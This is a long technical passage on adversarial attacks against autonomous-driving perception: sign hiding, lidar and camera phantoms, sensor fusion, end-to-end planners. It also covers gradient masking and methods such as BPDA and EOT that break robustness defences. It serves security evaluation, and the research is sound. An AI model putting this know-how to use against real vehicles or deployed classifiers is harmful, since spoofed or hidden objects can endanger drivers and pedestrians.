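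An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Drivers need a stop sign displayed before they pass it. A new speed limit applies only beyond the sign, so these cars display it as they go past. This criterion tests the whole sign-recognition system, but not whether a car would brake.

Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both, which made five functions to attack. Testing three attacks with two surrogates on each function gave 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times. In 28 of the 30, the car displayed the sign every time, so the attack failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

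The other two combinations, RP2 and SIB against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded in all three runs. The original RP2 paper had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in every run here. Transfer rates measured on academic detectors were therefore a poor guide to which attack would work on which car.

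Three runs provide little evidence about any single combination. An attack with a true success rate of 63% would still fail all three runs 5% of the time. The evidence for a low overall rate is stronger because 84 of the 90 runs failed, though many of them used the same cars and patterns.

### Cars that keep a sign in memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues then investigated why the attacks did so badly. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and drove past where it had been. Three of the four car models still treated the sign as present in every run. Tracking usually keeps an object for three seconds at most, so these cars must store the sign and its location until they have passed it. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

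Spatial memorisation makes signs harder to hide. One successful detection is enough for the car to store the sign, so the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. A false sign, by contrast, has to fool the car only once. If a car has m independent chances to store a sign, and the attack works with probability x each time, then

P(the real sign stays hidden) = xᵐ and P(a false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

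If a detector has 20 independent chances to detect a sign during a drive, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time must work on all 20, so it succeeds in only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of drives. An attack that makes a false sign appear 10% of the time has to work only once, so it succeeds in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of drives.

For the same x, hiding a sign is never more likely than making one appear. An attack can't both work every time and fail every time in one drive, so the probabilities of those two outcomes, xᵐ and (1 − x)ᵐ, add up to at most 1. Therefore xᵐ, the probability of hiding a sign, can't exceed 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ, the probability of making one appear.

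To apply this to measured data, the researchers needed success rates that vary with distance. Suppose they measure hiding rates h₁, …, hₙ in n equal distance bands over a detection distance d. A car at speed v that needs a time t to store a sign has m = d / (v · t) chances, or m/n in each band. The system-level hiding rate is then

SysHA = h₁^(m/n) · h₂^(m/n) · … · hₙ^(m/n).

For false signs with rates a₁, …, aₙ, it is

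SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁)^(m/n) · (1 − a₂)^(m/n) · … · (1 − aₙ)^(m/n).

In the first product, one weak band can ruin an attack that works well everywhere else. The table shows this for white-box attacks on academic detectors, with SysHA averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second:

| Attack | Average hiding rate | Rate in the weakest band | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
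| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

SIB kept a substantial success rate because it was not very weak in any band. Its version that makes false signs appear worked only about a third as often as the hiding version in individual frames, but its system-level success rate was 87.6%, almost twice the hiding version's. Similarly, one design made false signs appear in 22% more frames on average than a simpler design, but raised the system-level rate by only about 2 points because the simpler design already reached 98.2%.

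These formulas also assume that an attack's chances of success at different moments are independent. A pattern that works well at 20 metres will probably also work well at 15 metres in the same light. If an attack either worked throughout a drive or not at all, a 90% hiding rate in single moments would give a system-level rate of 90% instead of 12%. The true figure probably lies in between, so SysHA is likely to underestimate hiding attacks and SysAA to overestimate false signs.

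### What memorisation explains about the commercial tests

Memorisation can't fully explain why the attacks on commercial cars failed. One of the four models showed no evidence of memorising signs, yet all six attacks failed on it. The only model that any attack fooled did memorise signs, so the two successful patterns must have hidden the stop sign for the entire approach. Wang, Xie and colleagues present memorisation as a possible major factor. The attacks may also have failed to transfer because the cars' detectors differed too much from the surrogates.

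The test speed may also have affected the result. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover that distance at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Every car with spatial memorisation could store a sign within one second. If an attack hid the sign for 90% of one-second periods, and the periods were independent, it would succeed in about 10% of drives at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. The 6.67% could therefore be too low for normal traffic, although motion blur and vibration at higher speeds might also weaken the printed patterns.

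### When a second sensor has to agree

Sensor fusion gives the car several chances at the same moment, one from each sensor. Whether this helps against an attack depends on the fusion rule. Suppose an attacker targets the camera and the lidar and has an independent 50% chance of fooling each:

| Fusion rule | Chance of hiding a real object | Chance of creating a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an object if either sensor detects it | 25% | 75% |
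| Accept an object only if both sensors detect it | 75% | 25% |

A rule for combining sensor data that makes it harder to hide real objects also makes it easier to create phantom ones, and vice versa. Adding a sensor therefore doesn't protect a car against both kinds of attack unless the system can also identify which sensor is wrong.

An attacker can beat fusion by fooling both sensors with the same object. *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) did this with a physical object. According to a survey of sensor attacks by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, the object disturbs both sensors at once so that the car fails to detect it. An object's shape affects both the laser echoes and the camera image, so the two failures aren't independent, and the attacker doesn't have to synchronise two devices.

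Attacking the lidar alone can also work. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, chose the position of the forged points so that the lidar would dominate the fused result. The geometry of a camera helps to explain why position matters. A point with coordinates (X, Y, Z), where Z is its distance ahead, appears in the image at

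(f · X / Z, f · Y / Z).

Multiplying all three of a point's coordinates by the same number leaves its position in the image unchanged, so every point along one line of sight lands on the same pixel. If the attacker forges a car on the line of sight to a real one, the camera detects a car in that direction, and late fusion may accept the match.

The match gets worse as the phantom moves away from the real car. If the real car is 30 metres away and a phantom of the same size is in front of it at 25 metres, the phantom's box in the image is 1.2 times as wide and as high as the real car's. If the boxes share a centre, their overlap is 1 / 1.44, or 69%. With the phantom at 20 metres, the overlap falls to 44%. The fusion system's matching threshold therefore limits how far in front of the real car the phantom can be.

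Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, propose faking an object in both the camera and lidar data. An infrared projector would put the image of a car or pedestrian in the camera's view, while a second device would inject matching points into the lidar data. The attacker has to estimate the relative positions of the car's sensors so that the points fall on the right pixels. Both signals must also arrive within the same fusion cycle, which means within tens of milliseconds.

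They tested the idea by editing recorded data, without building either device. They inserted phantoms, half of them cars and half pedestrians, 20 to 40 metres ahead in 400 scenes from KITTI, then ran a system based on the PointPillars detector. It detected 342 of the phantoms, or 85.5%. A detection counted if it had the right label, a score above 0.5 and a box overlapping the intended position.

The experiment doesn't show how much the camera half of the attack contributed, because it doesn't compare the attack with forged lidar points alone. In the tests by Sun and colleagues described earlier, lidar points alone fooled PointPillars about 80% of the time. The two experiments used different points and placed phantoms at different distances, but the comparison suggests the lidar half could account for much of the 85.5%.

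Khan and Hasan also argue that the scores were high enough for later stages to accept the phantoms. The argument is more convincing for the phantom cars, which had a median score of 0.79, than for the phantom pedestrians, which had a median of 0.56. A later stage that required a score of at least 0.6 would discard more than half of the detected phantom pedestrians. The study didn't test tracking, planning or driving.

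Attacks are rarely tested against systems that use sensor fusion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues surveyed 59 attacks on detection or localisation and found that only 4 had been evaluated against such a system.

### Tracing an error through the pipeline

The same survey compares attacks tested on different systems by mapping each attack as a graph. Each node is an attack, an error in one module, or a physical consequence such as a collision. Each connection between nodes is labeled with a condition that must hold for the error to spread. For example, a lidar error may reach the planner only if the lidar dominates the fusion.

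Each node also has ratings for how precisely the attacker controls the error, how continuous the error is, how large it is and how close to the car it occurs. An attack that succeeds in less than 90% of frames gets at most a medium rating for continuity. Tracking can raise that rating to high because it fills the gaps between detections. An attack on tracking needs medium continuity, and an attack on prediction needs high.

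In the graph, a phantom created by lidar spoofing can lead to hard braking by two paths. The direct path requires a phantom very close to the car, which is difficult to forge against newer sensors. The other uses a more distant phantom whose predicted trajectory crosses the car's. The attacker then doesn't have to forge points at close range, but does have to make the phantom move consistently over many frames.

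Two experts drew each graph independently and then resolved their disagreements. The graphs can show that an attack lacks a necessary condition, but they contain no probabilities, so they give no estimate of how often an attack would cause a collision. They also cover only modular systems.

An attack that succeeds in a simplified test can fail against the full pipeline because of details in the software. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, earlier work attacked a neural prediction model that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths the paths of tracked objects and may skip prediction for those that move too slowly. An attack that makes a parked car appear about to pull out could therefore work on the prediction model in a laboratory but never reach it in Apollo.

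### How later stages can make an error worse

Some small errors grow because a later stage of the pipeline treats them as a different kind of event. Zhang, Luo and colleagues demonstrated three cases of this on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, using a fusion detector, a tracker and a prediction model.

In the first, they switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle". The tracker handles each class separately, so it started a new track for the motorcycle. After half a second, it dropped the car's track and with it the record of the car's motion. The new track was too short for the prediction model to use, so the system had no prediction for the car, even though the detector had found it in every frame.

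In the second case, a one-second delay added to the lidar data made the detector combine the current camera image with old lidar points. It misplaced several objects and missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In the third case, an error of less than a metre in the car's estimate of its own position shifted the apparent paths of all surrounding vehicles, and the prediction model then predicted that one of them would accelerate towards the car.

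The researchers inserted these errors directly and showed a representative case of each, so the results show that such amplification can happen but not how often it does. The results also depend on the software tested. A tracker that let an object's label change would probably have kept the car's track in the first case.

### Attacking every module of an end-to-end model

Some end-to-end driving models have modules for detection, tracking, prediction and planning, but train them together as one network. The modules pass internal features to one another instead of finished boxes or tracks, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through all of them and has to choose which output to attack.

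An attack on the final output maximises only the planning loss. *RobustE2E* (2024), a benchmark of end-to-end driving models, introduces a module-wise attack that maximises the sum of all the modules' losses,

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ.

It also makes changes in more places. As well as altering the camera images, it adds noise δᵢ to the features that pass from one module to the next. At each of k steps, the attacker updates every noise term together,

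δᵢ ← Π(δᵢ + (εᵢ / k) · sign(∇L)),

where ∇L is the gradient of the summed loss with respect to δᵢ. This is PGD applied at several points in the network at once, each with its own limit εᵢ.

An attacker who wants to cause a crash can waste part of the budget by attacking the detection loss. For example, a small change that makes the model miss a parked car on the far side of the road raises this loss but leaves the planned path the same. Attacking the planning loss avoids this problem. But if the plan hardly responds to small changes in the image, the gradient of the planning loss gives little guidance, while the loss of an earlier module may still point towards an error that eventually reaches the plan.

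Of the six white-box attacks in *RobustE2E*, the module-wise attack did the most damage. It also changed features inside the pipeline, while the other five changed only the images, so the result doesn't show that its objective was better. For the same objective, the best attack that can change both images and features is at least as strong as the best attack on images alone, because the attacker can always leave the features unchanged. Changing features also requires far more access. An attacker can use a sign or a screen to change what the camera records, but needs control of the software to add chosen noise between two modules. A fair test of the two objectives would change only the images and use the same budget and number of steps for both.

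The weakest attack was a version of PGD that limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The benchmark set the limit at 0.2 for every attack. If that number limited Euclidean length in this attack but the change to each pixel value in others, this attack had a much smaller budget. A change of 0.2 to each of 150,000 pixel values has a Euclidean length of about 77, almost 400 times the limit. The attack may therefore have been weak more because of its budget than because of its method.

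*RobustE2E* reports that noise in a single module worsened performance on all later tasks, and that complete driving systems amplified the models' weaknesses. Driving also has a feedback loop that tests on recorded images lack, because the car's movements change what its camera records next. If an attack turns a car 2 degrees off course at 15 metres per second, the car will be about half a metre to the side of its intended path after one second, and its next image will come from a position that may be rare in the training data.

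To test this feedback, the researchers added precomputed noise to the camera images in a simulator. They also attacked a small robot car from inside its software to try to make it veer right. The robot's hardware could run only a simple model that outputs target coordinates, so its behaviour can't show how much the feedback loop would amplify errors in the larger models.

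## Gradient masking: when a model only looks robust

An attacker who computes gradients through a whole pipeline needs every step to pass a useful gradient back to the input. If one step doesn't, the attack can fail even though adversarial examples exist. This is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking caused by a defence's design, such as rounding the input. Masking can also arise during training, when a network learns weights that make its gradients useless to an attacker. In both cases, the measured robust accuracy is too high because the attack missed adversarial examples.

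### A model that rounds its input

Suppose a model rounds its single input x to the nearest 0.1, which gives u, and answers "yes" if u is above 0.55. Its score is u − 0.55. When x is 0.62, u is 0.6 and the answer is "yes". An attacker wants a "no" and has a budget ε of 0.1, so he can change x to any value from 0.52 to 0.72.

The chain rule splits the gradient into one factor for each step:

d(score)/dx = d(score)/du · du/dx = 1 · 0 = 0.

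The second factor is zero because u stays at 0.6 for any x between 0.55 and 0.65. PGD therefore has no gradient to follow and stays at 0.62. Finite differences with a step of 0.001 also give zero, because 0.621 and 0.619 both round to 0.6. The model looks robust to both attacks, but every input from 0.52 up to 0.55 rounds to 0.5 and gets a "no".

Cruder methods find these inputs easily. The range that gives a "no" is 0.03 wide and the permitted range is 0.2 wide, so a random guess within the budget flips the answer 15% of the time. An attacker can also transfer an attack from a copy of the model without the rounding. The copy's score is x − 0.55, with a gradient of 1, so the attacker moves x down by the full budget to 0.52, which flips both the copy's answer and the real model's. Finite differences also work with a wider step of 0.1. The attacker then compares 0.72 and 0.52, which round to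 0.7 and 0.5 and give the correct slope of 1.

Random guessing works here only because there is one input. If the model had ten such inputs and answered "no" only when all ten rounded to 0.5, a random guess would succeed about 6 times in a billion. The transfer attack would still succeed at once by moving all ten inputs down.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

The rounding model has shattered gradients, meaning that they are missing or wrong. Numerical errors, such as dividing by a number very close to zero, can also cause this. The term also covers an operation whose gradient is correct at every point, if following it doesn't raise the loss over larger distances.

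Some defences produce stochastic gradients because they act randomly, for example by randomly resizing the image or switching off parts of the network. The gradient then differs between runs, so a step that raises the loss in one run may lower it in the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as a defence that feeds an image through the same network many times. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by one factor for each pass. If every factor is 0.8, the gradient shrinks to about 0.00001 of its size after 50 passes, and if every factor is 1.2, it grows about 9,000 times. A small gradient doesn't necessarily stop PGD, which uses the gradient's sign and ignores its size. But after 500 passes at 0.8, the gradient would be below 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero.

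### How attackers repair the gradient

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no usable gradient. Suppose a pipeline computes f(g(x)), where g is the rounding and f is the rest. The attacker runs the real g on the forward pass, but on the backward pass he uses the gradient of a smooth function that behaves similarly. If g changes its input only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, he can simply treat it as if it did nothing:

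∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x).

In the rounding example, this replaces the zero with a 1. With a step size of 0.02, the attacker moves x from 0.62 to 0.60, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.54. The model's answer stays "yes" for the first three steps and flips on the fourth.

He keeps the real rounding on the forward pass because the smooth version's answer can flip at a different point. If the threshold were 0.58, a copy without rounding would already answer "no" at 0.57, but the real model would round 0.57 to 0.6 and answer "yes". Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth version in both directions made the attack many times weaker on one defence and ineffective on another.

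For random defences, attackers use Expectation over Transformation (EOT). They raise the average loss over the random transformations t, and estimate its gradient from N samples:

∇ₓE[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)), y).

Suppose the true value of one gradient entry is 0.2 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single sample then has the wrong sign 42% of the time, but the average of 100 samples has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time.

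Reparameterisation helps with long loops. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the defence leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. He then searches over z instead of x. Since

f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)),

the loop g drops out of the calculation, and he no longer needs a gradient through it. He still has to keep h(z) within the budget around the original image.

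### Masking in ordinary pipeline steps

Many perception pipelines contain steps that mask gradients but weren't meant as defences. A camera that stores brightness in 256 levels rounds its input like the rounding model, but in finer steps. JPEG compression also rounds. Athalye and colleagues attacked both reduced colour depth and JPEG compression by treating each as the identity function on the backward pass.

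Cropping masks gradients only if it is random. A fixed crop gives every pixel outside it a zero gradient, which is correct because those pixels can't affect the output. If the crop's position changes from run to run, one gradient sample covers only the pixels inside that crop, so the attacker needs expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random crops, to cover the rest.

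Lidar detectors often sort points into cells, which is called voxelising when the cells are three-dimensional. Suppose the cells are 0.25 metres wide and a point lies 5.07 metres ahead, in the cell from 5.00 to 5.25. Moving the point by a centimetre doesn't change any cell's count, so the gradient is zero, although moving it 8 centimetres towards the car would put it in the next cell. A smooth approximation of the count divides the point between the two nearest cells according to its distance from their centres. Here, 0.78 of the point would count in its own cell and 0.22 in the next cell towards the car, and each centimetre moved towards the car would shift another 0.04. The attacker uses these fractions only on the backward pass and keeps the real counts on the forward pass.

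Camera detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes for each object, keep the one with the highest score and discard the rest. An attacker who wants to hide a van might face a box with a score of 0.94 and a discarded duplicate with 0.91. The gradient of the final list passes only through the first box. Once the attacker pushes its score below 0.91, the duplicate replaces it and has to be attacked in turn. A more effective attack lowers the scores of all the proposed boxes together, using a loss computed before the discarding step, and then runs the full detector to check the result. The video model in *FrameShield* had the same weakness.

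### The nine defences of 2018

These repairs come mainly from the study of nine conference defences by Athalye and colleagues, in which the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients all fell at least partly. The table gives the accuracy that each method kept on its own under the strongest attack:

| Method | What it does | Main attack | Dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | BPDA | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
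| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | BPDA and EOT | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs that lie at unusual distances from their neighbours | Confident errors built on the undefended model | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | EOT | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | EOT | ImageNet | 0% |
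| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | BPDA | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest one a generator network can produce | BPDA | MNIST digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | PGD | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples from an earlier model | Iterative gradient attack | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

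The datasets and budgets differ, so the figures aren't a ranking. For example, at a budget of 0.015, cascade adversarial training kept 15% and ordinary adversarial training kept over 70%.

The original tests of thermometer encoding were misleading. With ten levels, the encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, so a small change in brightness usually leaves the code unchanged. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. Examples transferred from another model had already reduced this to 67%, and BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack the developers used to generate the training examples.

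"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing as a defence, considered a stronger attack over many random patterns but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The defence enlarges a 299-pixel image to between 299 and 330 pixels and pads it to 331, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Expectation over transformation (EOT) doesn't need to try them all, since a random sample at each step is enough to estimate the average gradient. It reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

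Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN. They first used reparameterisation to find misclassified images among those the generator can produce. A perfect version of the defence would have returned these images unchanged, so it would have failed every time. The real one searches imperfectly for the nearest image the generator can produce and sometimes altered them, so the researchers needed a second attack, which succeeded 45% of the time. The defence's inaccurate search therefore accounts for some of the 55% of attempts that failed.

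Adversarial training is different because its gradients were evidently useful. The attack used them to cause errors on more than half of the images, and no repair lowered the accuracy below what the developers had claimed. But this robustness is limited to the kind of change used in training, so a model trained against small changes to each pixel may have little protection against changes measured in another way.

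### Wrong gradients in diffusion-based purification

Gradient masking remained a problem after these defences. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, still found no single procedure that handles it in both fixed and random systems.

Diffusion-based purification is the most prominent recent example. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. The defence deliberately adds noise to an input, hoping to drown out the attacker's change, then has the model remove the noise in many small steps and passes the cleaned image to a classifier. In the best-known version, DiffPure, the noisy image is

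x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n,

where n is random noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains.

This design combines randomness with a long chain of computation. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against such defences to both of these and to the memory needed to compute gradients. *ADBM* (2024) also found that memory requirements made full gradients hard to compute, and that earlier tests of DiffPure had been too weak. Memory use can be reduced by computing approximate gradients from fewer denoising steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that these differ from the exact gradients, and found that PGD with EOT was more effective than AutoAttack against these defences.

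Another way is checkpointing, which stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes the rest when the backward pass needs it. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) examined existing implementations and found errors in all of them. Some averaged over too few random samples. In others, rounding in a software library could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass, or the backward pass drew new random noise instead of reusing the old. For defences that use the input to guide the denoising, the code also ignored the part of the gradient that passes through this guidance.

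Most of these errors were in the evaluators' code, which failed to compute the defence's correct gradients even though they existed. With corrected gradients, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a previously reported 62.11% to 48.05% at a budget of 8/255, even though the new attack took 10 steps and some earlier ones had taken up to 100.

That test purified each finished adversarial image only once, which makes the result depend on luck. Suppose an image has an independent 20% chance of misclassification each time. It survives one purification 80% of the time and ten in a row only 11% of the time. If the system classifies ten purified copies and takes a majority vote, most of them have to be wrong for the attack to succeed, which happens less than 1% of the time. Kassis and colleagues therefore measured both the share of images that survived all ten purifications and the share that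 a majority vote got right:

| Attack on DiffPure | Earlier gradients, all ten correct | Corrected gradients, all ten correct | Corrected gradients, majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| Standard attack with full gradients | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |

The first two rows show the effect of the gradient errors most clearly, because the attack stayed the same and accuracy still fell by more than half. In the third row, the earlier figure comes from PGD and the corrected one from AutoAttack, so the change of attack may explain part of the difference.

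BPDA was a poor substitute for exact gradients here. It left 32.81% of images correct in all ten purifications and 72.27% correct by majority vote, compared with 17.19% and 39.45% for the standard attack. An evaluator who used only BPDA would have greatly overestimated the defence's robustness, even though BPDA provides a usable gradient.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) explains the failed attacks differently, arguing that averaging over all random purifications misleads the attacker, who should concentrate on the vulnerable ones. The corrected results give this little support. Under majority voting, DiffHammer beat the standard attack on DiffPure by 1.17 points, or 3 of the 256 test images. On a guided defence called GDMP, it did worse than the standard attack, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8%.

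Masking therefore explains much of DiffPure's original score, but probably not the 39% that remains under a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues attribute that remainder to randomness, which dilutes changes to individual pixels. This randomness is a real obstacle for an attacker within this budget, at least until someone finds a better attack.

The protection disappeared when the researchers allowed smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of how different two images look instead of by the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure then kept at most 3.13% accuracy under majority voting, and 0.78% with adversarial training added. These results don't refute a claim about 8/255, because they concern a different threat model. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack and got 0% accuracy for two standard purifiers. It reports that its own purifier held up substantially better,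 but it tested only 64 images, so each image accounts for about 1.6 percentage points of accuracy.

Gradient masking accounts for most of the reported robustness of MimicDiffusion, a later defence. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance gradient has no path from the output back to the input. The reported accuracy was 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradient and tested 128 purifications per image, only 2.73% of images were classified correctly every time. The stricter test accounts for some of this fall, but even a majority vote classified only 25.78% of images correctly.

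### Masking in some TRADES-trained models

Adversarial training can also produce masking, without any rounding or randomness in the finished model. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied a widely used variant that minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ)), with the maximum taken over all permitted changes δ.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities change when x changes to x + δ. The second term is small if the model is stable, but also if the attack used in training fails to find a δ that changes the probabilities substantially. Training can therefore reward a model for defeating that attack even if the model isn't stable.

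Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models several times with identical settings on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and varied only the random seed. Two of the runs show the difference:

| Run | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable model looked more robust than the regular one under PGD, but was about half as robust under AutoAttack. Developers often keep the version of a model that scores highest under PGD, as these researchers did, and here that would favour the model with masked gradients.

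Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With a batch size of 256, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3, and none at β = 6. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, with one run in six at β = 1 and none at the higher values. Reducing the learning rate during training removed the instability at β = 3 but not at β = 1, where three runs averaged 28.80% accuracy under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

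To detect masking during training, the researchers used the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). For the point xₖ that an attack has reached after k steps, it is

FOSC(xₖ) = max (x + δ − xₖ) · ∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y), over all permitted δ.

FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it were linear. A value near zero normally means the attack has converged, and a high value means it is stuck or jumping around. In the unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply while accuracy under PGD barely changed. FOSC would not flag the rounding model, though, because a zero gradient also gives a FOSC of zero.

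When FOSC passed a threshold, the researchers added random noise to the first ten batches of images in the next round of training. Across several seeds, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 27.63% to 24.50%, which is close to the regular runs. The extra PGD accuracy therefore came from gradient masking. The regular runs were somewhat robust, since they kept at least 20% accuracy under every attack.

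### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (June 2026) reported a large gain in accuracy under attack from changing how a classifier learns. During training, their model guesses a label and gets a reward if it is right, and half of its guesses are completely random. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training.

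Zou and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples for the new model still exist and are only harder to find. During the attack, successive gradients of the ordinary model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. For the new model, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the last one.

Their own figures show how badly PGD failed. The main test limited the Euclidean length of the whole change, and another limited the change to each pixel value. The two are easy to compare. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each of them by at most 16/255 gives a length of at most

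√3072 · 16/255 ≈ 3.48.

A length limit of 3.5 therefore permits every change that the 16/255 pixel limit permits, so true accuracy can't be higher under the length limit than under the pixel limit. But PGD left 65.52% accuracy under the length limit and only 4.18% under the pixel limit, so more than 60 points of the 65.52% were due to gradient masking.

A transfer test supports the same conclusion. With perturbations limited to a length of 7.0, adversarial examples built on the ordinary network reduced the new model's accuracy to 8.29%, far below its accuracy under direct attack.

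AutoAttack also removed most of the advantage, leaving 16.71% accuracy after its first attack, compared with 15.42% for ordinary training. This evidence is weaker than it seems because AutoAttack may have used a pixel limit. Its scores are close to those under PGD with a pixel limit of 8/255, where the two models had 15.76% and 13.35%. If AutoAttack did use a pixel limit, much of the fall from 55.77% comes from the different budget.

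Zou and colleagues also combined reinforcement learning with adversarial training, and some of that gain may be real. After all the attacks in AutoAttack, the combined model kept 32.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the difference was smaller, with 15.14% for the combined model and 13.95% for adversarial training alone. The combined model's 48.63% under PGD with a length limit of 7.0 still mostly reflects masking, because its accuracy was only 8.49% under a pixel limit of 16/255, which restricts the attacker more. The researchers left attacks designed against their training method to future work, so even the 32.41% may fall.

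## Agreement between attacks as evidence against gradient masking

An evaluator has to suspect that a model's gradients are masked before repairing them. The usual check for masking compares an attack that uses gradients with a black-box attack that doesn't. If the black-box attack does worse, many researchers conclude that the gradients are sound and the measured robustness is real.

### The inference and its premises

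Suppose an evaluator runs one white-box and one black-box attack on the same images, with the same goal and budget. Written out, the argument is:

1. If the model masks its gradients, the white-box attack misses adversarial examples.
2. The black-box attack doesn't use gradients, so it would find the examples that the white-box attack missed.
3. Accuracy would then be lower under the black-box attack.
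4. Accuracy was not lower under the black-box attack.
5. So the model doesn't mask its gradients.

The second premise is the weak one because an attack can avoid gradients and still fail, either by running out of queries or by relying on an unsuitable surrogate. For example, finite differences with a small step fail against the rounding model from the previous section, just as PGD does, even though adversarial examples exist.

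The opposite result, lower accuracy under the black-box attack, is much more conclusive. It means the black-box attack broke images that the white-box attack missed. A white-box attacker could have run the same black-box attack, so the reported white-box accuracy is too high. This is true whether the gradients are masked or the evaluator chose a bad step size, a bad loss or too few steps.

Suppose three attacks run on 1,000 images that the model classifies correctly:

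| Attack | Images broken | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 380 | 62% |
| Query attack | 520 | 48% |
| Transfer attack | 450 | 55% |
| At least one of the three | 590 | 41% |

Robust accuracy is at most 41% when every image that at least one attack could break is counted as a failure. PGD alone gives 62% because it missed 210 of those 590 images, and even the query attack missed 70.

An evaluator has to compare the attacks image by image, because two attacks can produce similar accuracies by breaking different images. Suppose the query attack had broken only 370 images, so that accuracy was 62% under PGD and 63% under the query attack. If no image had been broken by both attacks, they would have broken 750 together, and robust accuracy would be at most 25%. Any image that only the black-box attack breaks is a failure of the white-box attack, even if the white-box attack breaks more images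 in total.

### Five warning signs

The comparison between black-box and white-box attacks is one of five warning signs of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018:

| Warning sign | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | Whether the iterative attack gets stuck, since it should do at least as well with more steps |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box one | Whether following the gradient works worse than ignoring it |
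| An attack with no budget limit sometimes fails | Whether the attack works at all, since it could replace the whole image |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none | Whether the attack misses errors that are common within the budget |
| A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful | Whether the attack uses the extra room, since every change allowed before is still allowed |

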